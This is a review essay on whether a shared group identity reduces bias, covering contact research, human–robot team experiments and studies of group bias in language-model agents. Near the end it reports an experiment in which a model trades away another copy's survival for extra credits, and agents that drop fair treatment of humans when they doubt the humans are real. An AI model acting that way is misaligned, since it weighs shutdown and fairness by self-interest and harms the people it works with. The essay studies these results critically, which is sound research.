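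Researchers also rarely test whether an effect lasts. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, a review of research on contact between groups, covers hundreds of studies but found only 27 experiments that measured outcomes at least a day after the contact. Only 11 of those were about race or ethnicity.

Research on contact between groups shows how much estimates can shrink under stricter rules. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies of contact, which set a benchmark of about 0.4 standard deviations. *Has intergroup contact delivered* (Lowe, 2025) pooled 41 preregistered experiments and counted only the main outcomes that researchers had named in advance. The average effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, then about 53 times in 100, a randomly chosen person who had contact would have a better attitude than a randomly chosen person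 who had not, compared with 61 times at the older benchmark.

Lowe also found that in-person programs that met all four of Allport's conditions, which include common goals, worked no better than the rest. Gaertner and Dovidio expect those conditions to help by making people feel like one group. The result does not fit that expectation, although the programs may have met the conditions without producing that feeling. Contact also improved attitudes and behavior more toward the outgroup members whom participants had met than toward the rest of the outgroup, as Hewstone and Brown had warned.

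*What reduces prejudice in the real world?*, a meta-analysis of field experiments since 2009, gives a higher estimate, with attitudes improving by an average of 0.37 standard deviations across 34 versions of treatments and 7,522 participants. Some less common approaches, such as taking another person's perspective, may have worked better than contact. The gap between 0.37 and 0.1 could come from the different treatments or from selective reporting. Lowe's estimate is the safer guide to contact, because preregistration makes it harder to choose a favorable outcome afterwards.

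### Which effects are secure

The best-supported claim is that a message about a common identity can make people warmer toward a rival group, at least when both sides already accept the identity. The megastudy was preregistered and very large, so its result is unlikely to be due to a small sample or unpublished failures. A new group membership probably also changes how people sort one another, but the effect on memory is small and may be close to zero.

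Evidence about behavior is weaker. It comes mostly from small gifts, posters and brief favors, and the larger effects come from the smaller experiments. The longest follow-up in any of the large tests of common identity discussed here was two weeks. Guerra and colleagues' school program still had an effect a month after its last session, which suggests that repetition helps, but that was a single program for children.

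The model differs from its rivals in holding that recategorization reduces bias by giving people a sense of belonging to one group, a claim that remains largely untested at this scale. Voelkel and colleagues' draft lists six possible reasons why the treatments worked, including empathy, perceived similarity and unity against a common enemy, but not this sense of belonging. Empathy and similarity accounted statistically for much of the improvement in feelings. The megastudy also had no dual-identity version to compare with the other texts, so the choice between the two forms of recategorization still depends on much smaller experiments.

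## Experiments that put people and machines in one group

Rival parties, university faculties and soccer fans are all made up of people, so a larger group that includes both sides already exists. People and machines have no ready-made group like this. Researchers began creating one in the 1990s, first with computers that displayed prepared text and later with simple robots. The technology is out of date, since current AI systems can hold a conversation and carry out long tasks by themselves. But the experiments are still useful evidence of how people treat a machine after someone tells them it is on their side.

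### A shared name or a shared grade

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) used a survival problem much like the one in Gaertner and Dovidio's experiments with trios. Each of 56 students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a cosmetic mirror, by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. The student then exchanged views on each item with a computer and ranked the items again.

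The researchers varied two things independently. They told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and told the other half that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". They also told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and told the rest that only their own work would count. This design can separate the effect of a shared name from the effect of shared rewards, which the 1989 trio experiment had changed together.

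The table shows how much of the variation in each measure the two changes account for, calculated from the test statistics in the article.

| Measure | Team label | Shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling like a team with the computer | 2% | 19% |
| Feeling similar to the computer | 0% | 17% |
| Feeling cooperative | 0% | 35% |
| Openness to the computer's influence | 0% | 22% |
| Rated quality of its information | 2% | 14% |
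| Rated friendliness of its information | 1% | 9% |
| Moving one's ranking toward the computer's | 0% | 17% |

All seven effects of the shared evaluation were statistically reliable, and none of the label's effects were. The last row is the most interesting because it measures behavior. The researchers had generated the computer's ranking by applying a fixed rule to the student's own, so an item the student ranked second, for example, came out fifth. Students who shared an evaluation with the computer therefore moved further toward a ranking with no particular merit.

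Nass and colleagues are too confident when they argue that the sample was large enough to detect an effect of the label because the test statistics for it were so low. With 28 students on each side of the comparison, the experiment would miss a true effect of a third of a standard deviation more than 75% of the time. Still, the label clearly mattered less than the shared evaluation.

The experiments also suggest that a label may work only when it makes people feel they depend on one another. This resembles the reciprocity account of favoritism between people. A student who shares a grade with a computer also has a practical reason to listen to it, whether or not the student feels part of a team with it.

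The experiment tested what makes a person feel like a machine's teammate, which is only the first step in Gaertner and Dovidio's theory. It did not test recategorization, because the students had no earlier group to merge with the computer's and the researchers did not measure bias against anyone.

### Robots as compatriots and teammates

A label may have more effect if it refers to a group that people already care about. In *Social categorization of social robots*, Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012) asked people about a humanoid robot, named Armin or Arman, that belonged either to their own nation or to another. Participants rated its warmth, its design, how much of a mind it seemed to have, how close they felt to it and whether they wanted contact with it. They favored the "German" robot, according to *The Psychologist*. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt thought manufacturers might use this by giving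 a robot a local name in each country where they sell it.

Participants did not depend on this robot for anything, so shared rewards can't explain their preference. But a national name also brings in people's existing opinions of the other country. Researchers later avoided this problem by using a minimal group, one formed for reasons with no social meaning. They told 45 people that they did or did not share such a group with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Those who shared a group with the robot rated it more favorably, saw it as more human, and were more willing to interact with robots in general. This last result looks like a small case of the generalization that Hewstone and Brown doubted.

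Ratings have no consequences, so Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, measured whom people would choose to hurt. She put 81 students into teams of two people and two robots, and each team competed against a similar team at guessing prices. After some rounds, participants assigned a blast of noise to each of the eight players. The volumes ran from 80 to 135 decibels, and a chart marked 120 as the threshold of pain. No two players could receive the same volume, so participants could not treat everyone equally. Fraune told them that the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for people.

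Participants gave softer blasts to the robots on their own team than to the people on the other team. This happened even when the robots were iRobot Creates, wheeled discs with the body of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which could only beep. On the scale used in the table above, the difference between these robots and the human opponents accounts for 24 percent of the variation. The overall difference between the two teams accounts for 59 percent, and that between people and robots for 18 percent. Such figures tend to be higher when every participant judges every target, so they aren't directly comparable with those from 1996. The 59 percent may also be inflated, because the average for people on the participant's own team seems to include the blasts participants gave themselves. This doesn't affect the 24 percent, which compares robot teammates with human opponents.

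Liking does not explain why participants spared the robots, since they rated their attitude toward robot teammates at 5.64 out of 7 and toward human opponents at 5.57. They also thought the robots had less capacity for feeling than the opponents (3.67 against 5.46) and less capacity for thought and planning (4.22 against 5.54). Fraune states the opposite about these two capacities in the article's text, but the averages reported there are clearly higher for the opponents.

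However, when Fraune asked directly about the noise, participants did not think it hurt the human opponents more than the robots. Most had probably accepted what she told them. If they thought both would suffer equally, they were choosing between a teammate and an opponent, not judging a person's pain less important than a machine's.

Shared rewards could also explain much of the favoritism. Each team's answer was the average of its members' guesses, so participants had a reason to avoid disturbing a teammate. Participants who found their robot teammates more useful gave them softer blasts (a correlation of −0.33), as did those who felt more strongly that they and the robots were a group (−0.26). Fraune varied who was on the participant's team, but both teams contained people and robots from the start, so the experiment tested the effect of team membership but not of merging two groups into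 one.

*Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* (de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues, 2021) reports online experiments in which participants competed in pairs to react quickly to a square on the screen. The researchers reshuffled the pairs every ten rounds, so a teammate could later become an opponent. One experiment had 87 participants and used Cozmo, a small machine-like robot, while another had 93 and used the robot Nao. After each round, participants reported how good and how bad they felt about each player's result.

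Participants felt better when a teammate won than when an opponent did, and took more pleasure in an opponent's defeat than in a teammate's. This bias was about the same for robots as for people, and about as strong for Cozmo as for the more human-looking Nao. Because players changed sides, a robot's looks or character can't explain why participants cared more about it as a teammate.

Some of the apparent empathy may be pleasure at one's own success, though, because participants won a round whenever a teammate did. De Jong and colleagues asked about each player separately, but people may not separate their feelings about a teammate's win from their feelings about their own. The bias was stronger in people who identified more with their team, which fits the identity account, although people who cared more about winning might have shown the same pattern.

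### A machine with a familiar face

In all of these games, participants shared an interest with the machine. When a person and a machine can exploit each other, people tend to cooperate less with the machine than with another person. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2019) tested whether a shared culture would reduce this gap.

In one experiment, 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. A player in this game earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Points counted as tickets in a $30 lottery. Some participants were told their partner was another participant, and others that it was an autonomous machine. The partner was shown with a computer-generated face typical of either the participant's own country or the other one.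 In fact, everyone played against the same program, which defected first and then copied the participant's previous move.

Participants cooperated with a partner from the other culture 41.2 percent of the time if they thought the partner was a person and 34.5 percent if they thought it was a machine. This gap disappeared when the partner was from their own culture. The researchers conclude that a cue of shared culture can offset the bias against machines.

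The averages suggest a less encouraging explanation. Cooperation with same-culture partners averaged about 37.3 percent and barely differed between human and machine partners, so both rates must have been close to that figure.

| Partner's apparent culture | Person | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different from the participant's | 41.2% | 34.5% | 6.7 points |
| Same as the participant's | about 37% | about 37% | about 0 |

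Cooperation with machines rose by about 3 points, while cooperation with people fell by about 4, so more than half of the reduction in the gap came from treating people worse. Gaertner and Dovidio's theory predicts the rise but not the fall. De Melo and colleagues noticed that when the partner's face showed no emotion, participants tended to be more generous to foreigners than to people from their own country. They suggested that people may overcompensate to avoid seeming prejudiced.

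They also analyzed the two kinds of partner separately and did not directly test whether the gaps differed. By a rough calculation from their figures, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. The evidence that a familiar face helps is therefore weak, even with a sample of 945.

The partner's emotional expressions mattered more. Some partners showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant, while others showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploitation. With partners from the other culture, participants cooperated 45.4 percent of the time when the expressions followed the first pattern and 29.3 percent when they followed the second. When the expressions signaled cooperation, participants no longer treated machines reliably worse than people. The reciprocity account would predict this, because a sign that the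 partner wants to cooperate is more useful to a player than a sign of where it comes from.

### Feeling part of a mixed team

People may favor a robot teammate and still feel less attached to the team because it includes a robot. In *Sharing a work team with robots*, Savela, Kaakinen and colleagues (2020) asked 1,003 Americans to imagine joining a new team at work, varying only who the four teammates were. Participants then answered questions about how invested they were in the team (for example, whether they were glad to belong) and how much they felt they had in common with its members.

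| Imagined teammates | Identification overall | Investment in the team | Having much in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 4.88 | 4.92 | 4.76 |
| Three people and a robot | 4.67 | 4.72 | 4.53 |
| Four robots | 3.85 | 4.07 | 3.30 |

One robot on a team reduced people's identification with the team by about 0.2 standard deviations, and four robots reduced it by more than 0.8. A second study, with 969 people, also found that robots lowered identification with the team. People with a more positive attitude toward robots identified more with the mixed teams.

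Savela and colleagues suggest that people feel their identity is under threat when humans are a minority on the team. This would be a kind of distinctiveness threat, but a simpler explanation is that someone who works with four robots has no human colleagues to talk to. In a related study, *Emotional reactions to robot colleagues in a role-playing experiment* (Savela, Oksanen and colleagues, 2021), participants wrote short posts about working with either robots or humans. Those who wrote about robots were less enthusiastic, apparently because the situation seemed odd and lacked social interaction. Participants in both studies only imagined the robots, so actual experience might change their answers in either direction.

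Experiments with real robots have found that attachment to a machine can also divide a team. *Subgroup Formation in Human–Robot Teams* (You and Robert) studied 44 teams of two people and two robots, in which each person worked with one of the robots. When people identified with their own robot, the team tended to split into subgroups of one person and one robot, rather than into humans and machines. Identifying with the whole team inhibited this split.

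Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing recategorization, because it included both smaller groups and a larger one that might overcome the division. But it concerns whether two people with robots can form one team, which is a different question from whether people come to see machines in general as part of "us".

In another experiment, with 54 teams, You and Robert found that identification with a robot increased trust in robots, while identification with the team increased trust in teammates. A shared team identity may therefore not be enough to make people trust the machines on their team. In a further experiment, 57 teams used robots to move five water bottles from one place to another. Some of the teams first chose a name and put on jerseys, which their robots wore too. This had only a marginally significant effect on people's attachment to the robots, according to the University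 of Michigan's *Humans and robots*. More attached teams also performed better, but they may have become attached because their robots worked well.

Methods that reduce prejudice between people don't always reduce prejudice toward machines. In the experiment reported in *Diversity Training With Robots*, participants who took a robot's perspective did not develop better attitudes toward robots. Trying to suppress stereotypes while reflecting on a robot's everyday life helped more.

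### Machines as the common out-group

A machine may improve relations between people more by staying outside their group than by joining it. Robots could unite people as a rival team may have united the merged trios of 1989. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested this idea in six studies in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, explicitly applying Gaertner and Dovidio's model. They argue that the differences between Christians and Muslims may seem smaller next to the difference between humans and robots.

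In the third study, 599 people rated how they would feel about having an immigrant or someone of a different race, religion or sexual orientation in five roles, including their doctor and their child's spouse. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and they rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. In the fourth study, 729 people divided bonuses among the members of an imaginary community. Participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers when all the members were human, and $1.29 less when some were robots. The $1.29 gap could have been due to chance.

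Jackson and colleagues pooled their studies and estimated that prejudice fell by 0.26 standard deviations. They had announced the hypotheses of the third and fourth studies in advance, which makes both results more credible. But the ratings in the third study could have risen without any sense of a common humanity, because almost any person may seem like a good son-in-law when compared with a robot.

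The article's opening correlational study is weaker. It found that people who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced against human groups. But before running the regressions, the researchers expressed each person's answers relative to that person's own average. This tends to produce negative relationships automatically, because someone who rates robots above their own average must rate something else below it.

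The last two studies measured the feeling of common humanity itself. In the fifth, 583 people each wrote about either what they had eaten for breakfast, a situation that had made them anxious, or the growing robot workforce. They then sorted 12 groups, such as immigrants, Catholics and left-wing extremists, into a box with themselves or a separate box. On average, those who wrote about robots put one more group in the box with themselves. But they were no less prejudiced on any of the three measures.

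The experiment strengthened a feeling of shared membership but left bias unchanged, which comes close to the result that would count most clearly against the common in-group identity model. Jackson and colleagues attribute the unchanged bias to chance or to the sorting task, which may have distracted people from what they had just written about. They emphasize instead that people who included more groups were less prejudiced. That is only a correlation, and tolerant people would presumably include more groups anyway.

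The sixth study, with 607 people, supports the model better. A short text about robots raised both identification with humanity and ratings of human out-groups. Identification rose by 0.65 points, and each point went with a rating 3.16 points higher, so identification accounts for 2.05 points of the 5.19-point rise in ratings, or about two-fifths. The researchers nevertheless describe the effect as fully mediated. The text also asked readers to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which may have suggested the answer the researchers hoped for.

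Real automation may have the opposite effect. Jackson and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found that prejudice had increased more where automation had advanced faster, partly because unemployment had risen. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* likewise describes automation as a source of tension between native-born workers and immigrants. People competing for fewer jobs may blame each other, even though they have more in common with each other than with a robot. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't refute the experiments, but it suggests that thinking about robots for a few minutes may not have the same effect as living with them for decades.

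### "Teammate" or "tool"

Researchers now commonly write about "human-AI teams", but they use the phrase for very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 experimental papers and sorts the teams into five types. In one experiment, a person and a facial recognition system decided who could enter a building. In another, two people and an AI system took reconnaissance photographs on a simulated flight. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one type apply to another, and they could not find a clear point at which an AI system changes from a tool to a teammate. One criterion they discuss is how much each member's results depend on what the others do, which was also what mattered to the students in 1996.

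Recent experiments have varied only what an AI system is called. In one, researchers asked 505 American undergraduates to imagine that an AI system was joining their team at work, and called it either a "teammate" or a "tool". Students who read "teammate" attributed more conscious experience to the system and more agency, meaning the capacity to plan and pursue goals. Students who saw more agency in it also expected it to be more useful. But after the researchers controlled for perceived agency and experience, the word "teammate" had a negative effect on expected usefulness.

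| Expectation of the AI system, on a seven-point scale | Effect of "teammate" through greater agency | Remaining effect of "teammate" |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact with it | +0.13 | −0.35 |

For two of these three measures, the label made no reliable difference overall. It may have helped by making the system seem more capable but hurt in some other way, perhaps because students found the word inappropriate. The label was also associated with more trust in the system's competence, through greater perceived agency, and with more emotional trust, through greater perceived experience. These are again mediation analyses, so they can't establish that seeing a mind in the system caused the trust.

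The researchers also excluded almost half of the 950 students who started, partly for failing questions about what they had read. If "teammate" confused more people than "tool" did, the students left in the two conditions may not have been comparable, as in the chatbot experiment on immigration.

A companion experiment with 485 students compared the labels "teammate" and "support" for both AI and human newcomers. The label made little difference to how students saw a human. Students rated an AI system's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called "teammate" and 4.35 when it was called "support", a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Presumably, people assume that a human colleague can think but are less sure how to describe an AI system.

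The same researchers surveyed 751 employees who used AI at work and found that those who already saw it as a teammate accepted it more readily. This may only mean that people who like a system describe it warmly. Still, the survey measured how people saw the AI, which matters for Gaertner and Dovidio's theory because an employer who announces a single group may not get people to see one. The experiments with students tested the effect of the announcement but did not measure whether anyone felt part of the same group as the AI system.

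These studies also measured expectations of an imaginary system, so they can't show whether calling a system a teammate makes people accept its mistakes, hold it responsible for failures or work better with it. Greater trust would be harmful if it led people to follow bad advice. In the 1996 experiment, being evaluated jointly with a computer was enough to move students toward its arbitrary ranking.

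## Experiments on group bias in language-model agents

The experiments with robots and computers looked at how people treat machines. AI systems now also make decisions that affect people, so it matters how they treat us. Gaertner and Dovidio's remedy could help only if these systems favor one group over another.

Most of today's AI systems are built on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers call a model an agent when it makes choices or takes actions as well as answering questions. Social identity theory traces favoritism to people's wish to think well of themselves, but a model could show the same pattern without that wish. If people write more kindly about "us" than about "them", a model that predicts their writing will tend to do so too. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on this research, makes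 a similar argument. Training rewards a model for predicting likely words, whether or not they are true, so it probably absorbs people's prejudices.

### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models. Each model wrote at least 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and a separate program classified them as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a positive sentence were after "We are", and how many times higher the odds of a negative one were after "They are". A value of 1 means no bias.

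| Source of the sentences | Positive after "We are" | Negative after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by people, mostly from the web | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models that simply continued the words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| People in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

Odds can make a difference look larger than it is. If 30 percent of "They are" sentences were positive, odds 1.93 times as high would put the share of positive "We are" sentences at about 45 percent. Most of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the human average, as we would expect if they were copying their training text.

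Companies usually train a model further before releasing it, first to follow instructions and then to give answers that people prefer. Models trained on people's preferences showed less of both biases, while training to follow instructions reliably reduced only the hostility toward "them". But many of these models received a longer prompt that included a random sentence from the web, which may explain part of the difference. The few models that could handle both prompts gave mixed results, and one showed more bias with the longer prompt.

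The best evidence that the bias comes from the training text is an experiment by Hu and colleagues, who gave several older models extra training on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The first ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 and the second from 1.83 to 6.50. When they repeated the training on one small model after removing the posts' positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them", its bias ended up close to or below its original level. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports similar differences in Chinese. In that study, training models to follow instructions often made their tone toward the two groups more equal, but a gap in toxic language was more persistent.

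The "we" in these sentences can refer to people. One model's "we" was "a group of talented young people". The study therefore shows that models reproduce the way people write about groups, but not that they count other AI systems as their own group or treat anyone unfairly.

### Dividing points among agents and humans

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 language-model agents a version of Tajfel's minimal-group task. All the agents ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. In one condition, the researchers split the agents at random into two groups. In the second, they put all 64 in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

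Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 gave both the same or nearly the same number of points, and lower-numbered columns gave more to the member of the agent's own group. In one version, column 1 gave 18 points to the agent's own group and 6 to the other, and column 7 gave 12 to each. The three versions differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained.

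| Loss to the other group per point gained | Both recipients from own group | One from each group, others are agents | One from each group, others are humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About one point | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents clearly favored their own group over other agents, most strongly when the other group lost least as a result. In the half-point version, favoritism also increased the total points, since column 7 gave each recipient −2 while column 3 gave 11 and −10. But a preference for larger totals can't easily explain the bias, because agents choosing between two members of their own group could increase the total in the same way and on average stayed near the middle. Reversing the one-point table didn't remove the pattern either, so agents weren't just choosing low numbers.

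The favoritism disappeared when the other group was human. Wang and colleagues think the models learned favoritism from human text but also learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when they identify the other party as human. When agents came to doubt that the humans were real, the favoritism returned, and in some conditions it was as strong as it had been against other agents.

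Reciprocity might explain part of the original bias, because each agent was told that its final outcome depended on how others divided their points. Yamagishi's team removed this dependence from the experiment with people. But an agent facing a human group still had other agents in its own group who could return a favor, so reciprocity alone doesn't obviously explain why the favoritism would vanish.

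The comparison between agents and humans is hard to interpret because the instructions told every agent that it was a student at a boarding school. One agent even said it chose as it did to reward "my classmate". Agents in the first condition may therefore have already assumed that the others were human students. If so, the explicit statement that the others were human changed their behavior, and we can't be sure they had previously thought of the others as machines. The school was also a superordinate group that included both sides, yet it did not prevent the bias. This is weak evidence against recategorization, because the school was only part of the background.

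All 64 agents were also copies of one model. They are closer to one participant answering many times than to 64 different people, so the small p-values are little evidence about other models.

Labeling a source "human" doesn't always make a model treat it better. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4 combine pairs of forecasts, some labeled as coming from a human and some from an algorithm. After adjusting for earlier errors, GPT-4 gave human forecasts about 1.5 points less weight, on a scale from 0 to 100, than forecasts from an unidentified source. It did not reliably give algorithm forecasts less weight. Feng and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 penalized human errors more harshly, but in their analysis of forecasters with large errors, the estimated penalty per unit of error is slightly greater for the algorithm. The lower weight for human forecasts may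 reflect an estimate of who forecasts well, and a model could make that estimate and still divide points fairly.

### What a common label might do

Suppose a company tells an AI agent that it and its human coworkers are all members of the "Blue Team". There are at least three possibilities:

- The label could help. If the agent favors whoever counts as "us", the human coworkers would now benefit from that favoritism.
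- It could do nothing. Humans already received equal treatment in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so there was no bias against them left to remove.
- It could do harm. If fair treatment depends on the agent recognizing a human, a label that replaces "human" with "Blue Team member" would remove the cue.

The third possibility is the most worrying, and it gives a reason to prefer a dual identity to a one-group representation, because "the human members of the Blue Team" keeps the cue that "the Blue Team" omits. This is an inference from one experiment on one small model.

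Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would describe humans and AI systems to a model as one team, in its instructions or its training, and then measure whether the model's group bias changes. Jeboda and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for a shared identity, but they measured the attitudes of the people it talked to. The closest experiments on models involve only AI systems.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. In one game the agents had to agree on a leader, and in another they voted to remove members until only a few remained. The whole group succeeded or failed together. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to follow one another's votes, and scored how well these clusters matched the model families, from about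 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The table shows the results for groups with three agents from each of three families.

| What the agents saw | Choosing a leader | Removing members |
|---|---|---|
| No family names | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| False family names | 0.35 | 0.69 |

When the names were false, the clusters matched them much better than they matched the actual models, where the scores were only 0.10 and 0.13. Arbitrary colors also split the groups. Across the cooperative tasks, visible labels reduced the average success rate from 96 to 81 percent.

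A shared goal, which helped at Robbers Cave, did not stop these agents from dividing along labels. This division is not necessarily favoritism, because agents that have to agree on someone and have little other information may use a label to coordinate. In the removal game, getting rid of every family but one was an obvious way to win. Labels also reduced correct answers on difficult science questions by about a tenth, but those groups still had to elect a leader, whose answer counted for everyone, so they may also have used labels to coordinate.

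Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding labels that the agents don't need. This makes sense for a group of only AI systems, but in a group that includes people, hiding who is human might remove the information that led Wang and colleagues' agents to treat humans fairly. Del Giudice and colleagues also had no condition in which all the agents shared a new name, so their experiment tested the effect of showing or hiding subgroups, not of merging them.

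In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) came closer to changing identity itself and used much newer models. Each model had to earn credits to keep running, and chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another AI system. Sometimes the other system was an exact copy of the model with the same conversation history. The researchers called this copy either the model's "continuation" or a "fork", and otherwise described it identically.

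The word strongly affected the behavior of OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6. The model often accepted its own shutdown so that a "continuation" could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". It was also quite willing to let a "continuation" be shut down if it received 100 more credits itself. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it acted as if only the combined total mattered. A very close shared identity may therefore make a model more willing to sacrifice itself for the other party, but also to sacrifice the other party. That would be bad for a human teammate, although "continuation" suggests a future self, a much closer tie than being on the same team.

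A label can also have little effect because a model shows little bias to begin with. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually valued other systems' credits as highly as its own, however the researchers described those systems. One exception was a system that spent its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. GPT Sol gave more away when future partners could see its choices, as the reciprocity account predicts. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can greatly alter what current models do, so none of these results is a safe guide to behavior in other settings.

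Rivalry may also matter. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), teams of agents played the prisoner's dilemma in a tournament. Repeated play within teams, combined with competition between them, substantially increased cooperation, even in one-off encounters. This doesn't show whether a team name would increase cooperation without a rival team.

### How one developer describes the relationship

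Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values that the company hopes to give its Claude models, partly by training them on documents like this one. Anthropic would like Claude to share its concerns about AI "as a fellow stakeholder in the outcome", and describes careful AI development as a path toward "mutual flourishing for both AI and humanity".

These phrases suggest a common project, but Anthropic does not describe humans and AI systems as the same kind of thing. It writes that Claude may be humanlike in many ways, "yet Claude is not a human". This is closest to what Gaertner and Dovidio call a dual identity. Anthropic also writes that Claude doesn't have to think of other AI systems as sharing its character or values, which may discourage Claude from treating them as an in-group that excludes humans.

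Anthropic and Claude are far from equal. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, and acknowledges "important asymmetries of information (and of power more generally)" between them. It says the relationship between Claude and humanity, including what each owes the other, "is still being worked out". Saguy and colleagues recommended that unequal groups discuss both what they share and what divides them. Anthropic does some of each in its document, although this means the stronger side wrote it.

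All of this describes what Anthropic intends. The company calls its training methods "imperfect and imprecise" and expects that parts of Claude's character will not match the description. Perrault and Wilder's experiment can't show that the constitution made Fable generous, because Fable differs from GPT Sol in many other ways and its partners were all AI systems. A proper test would involve training otherwise identical models with and without the passages about humans and AI, then comparing how they divide points between humans and AI systems.
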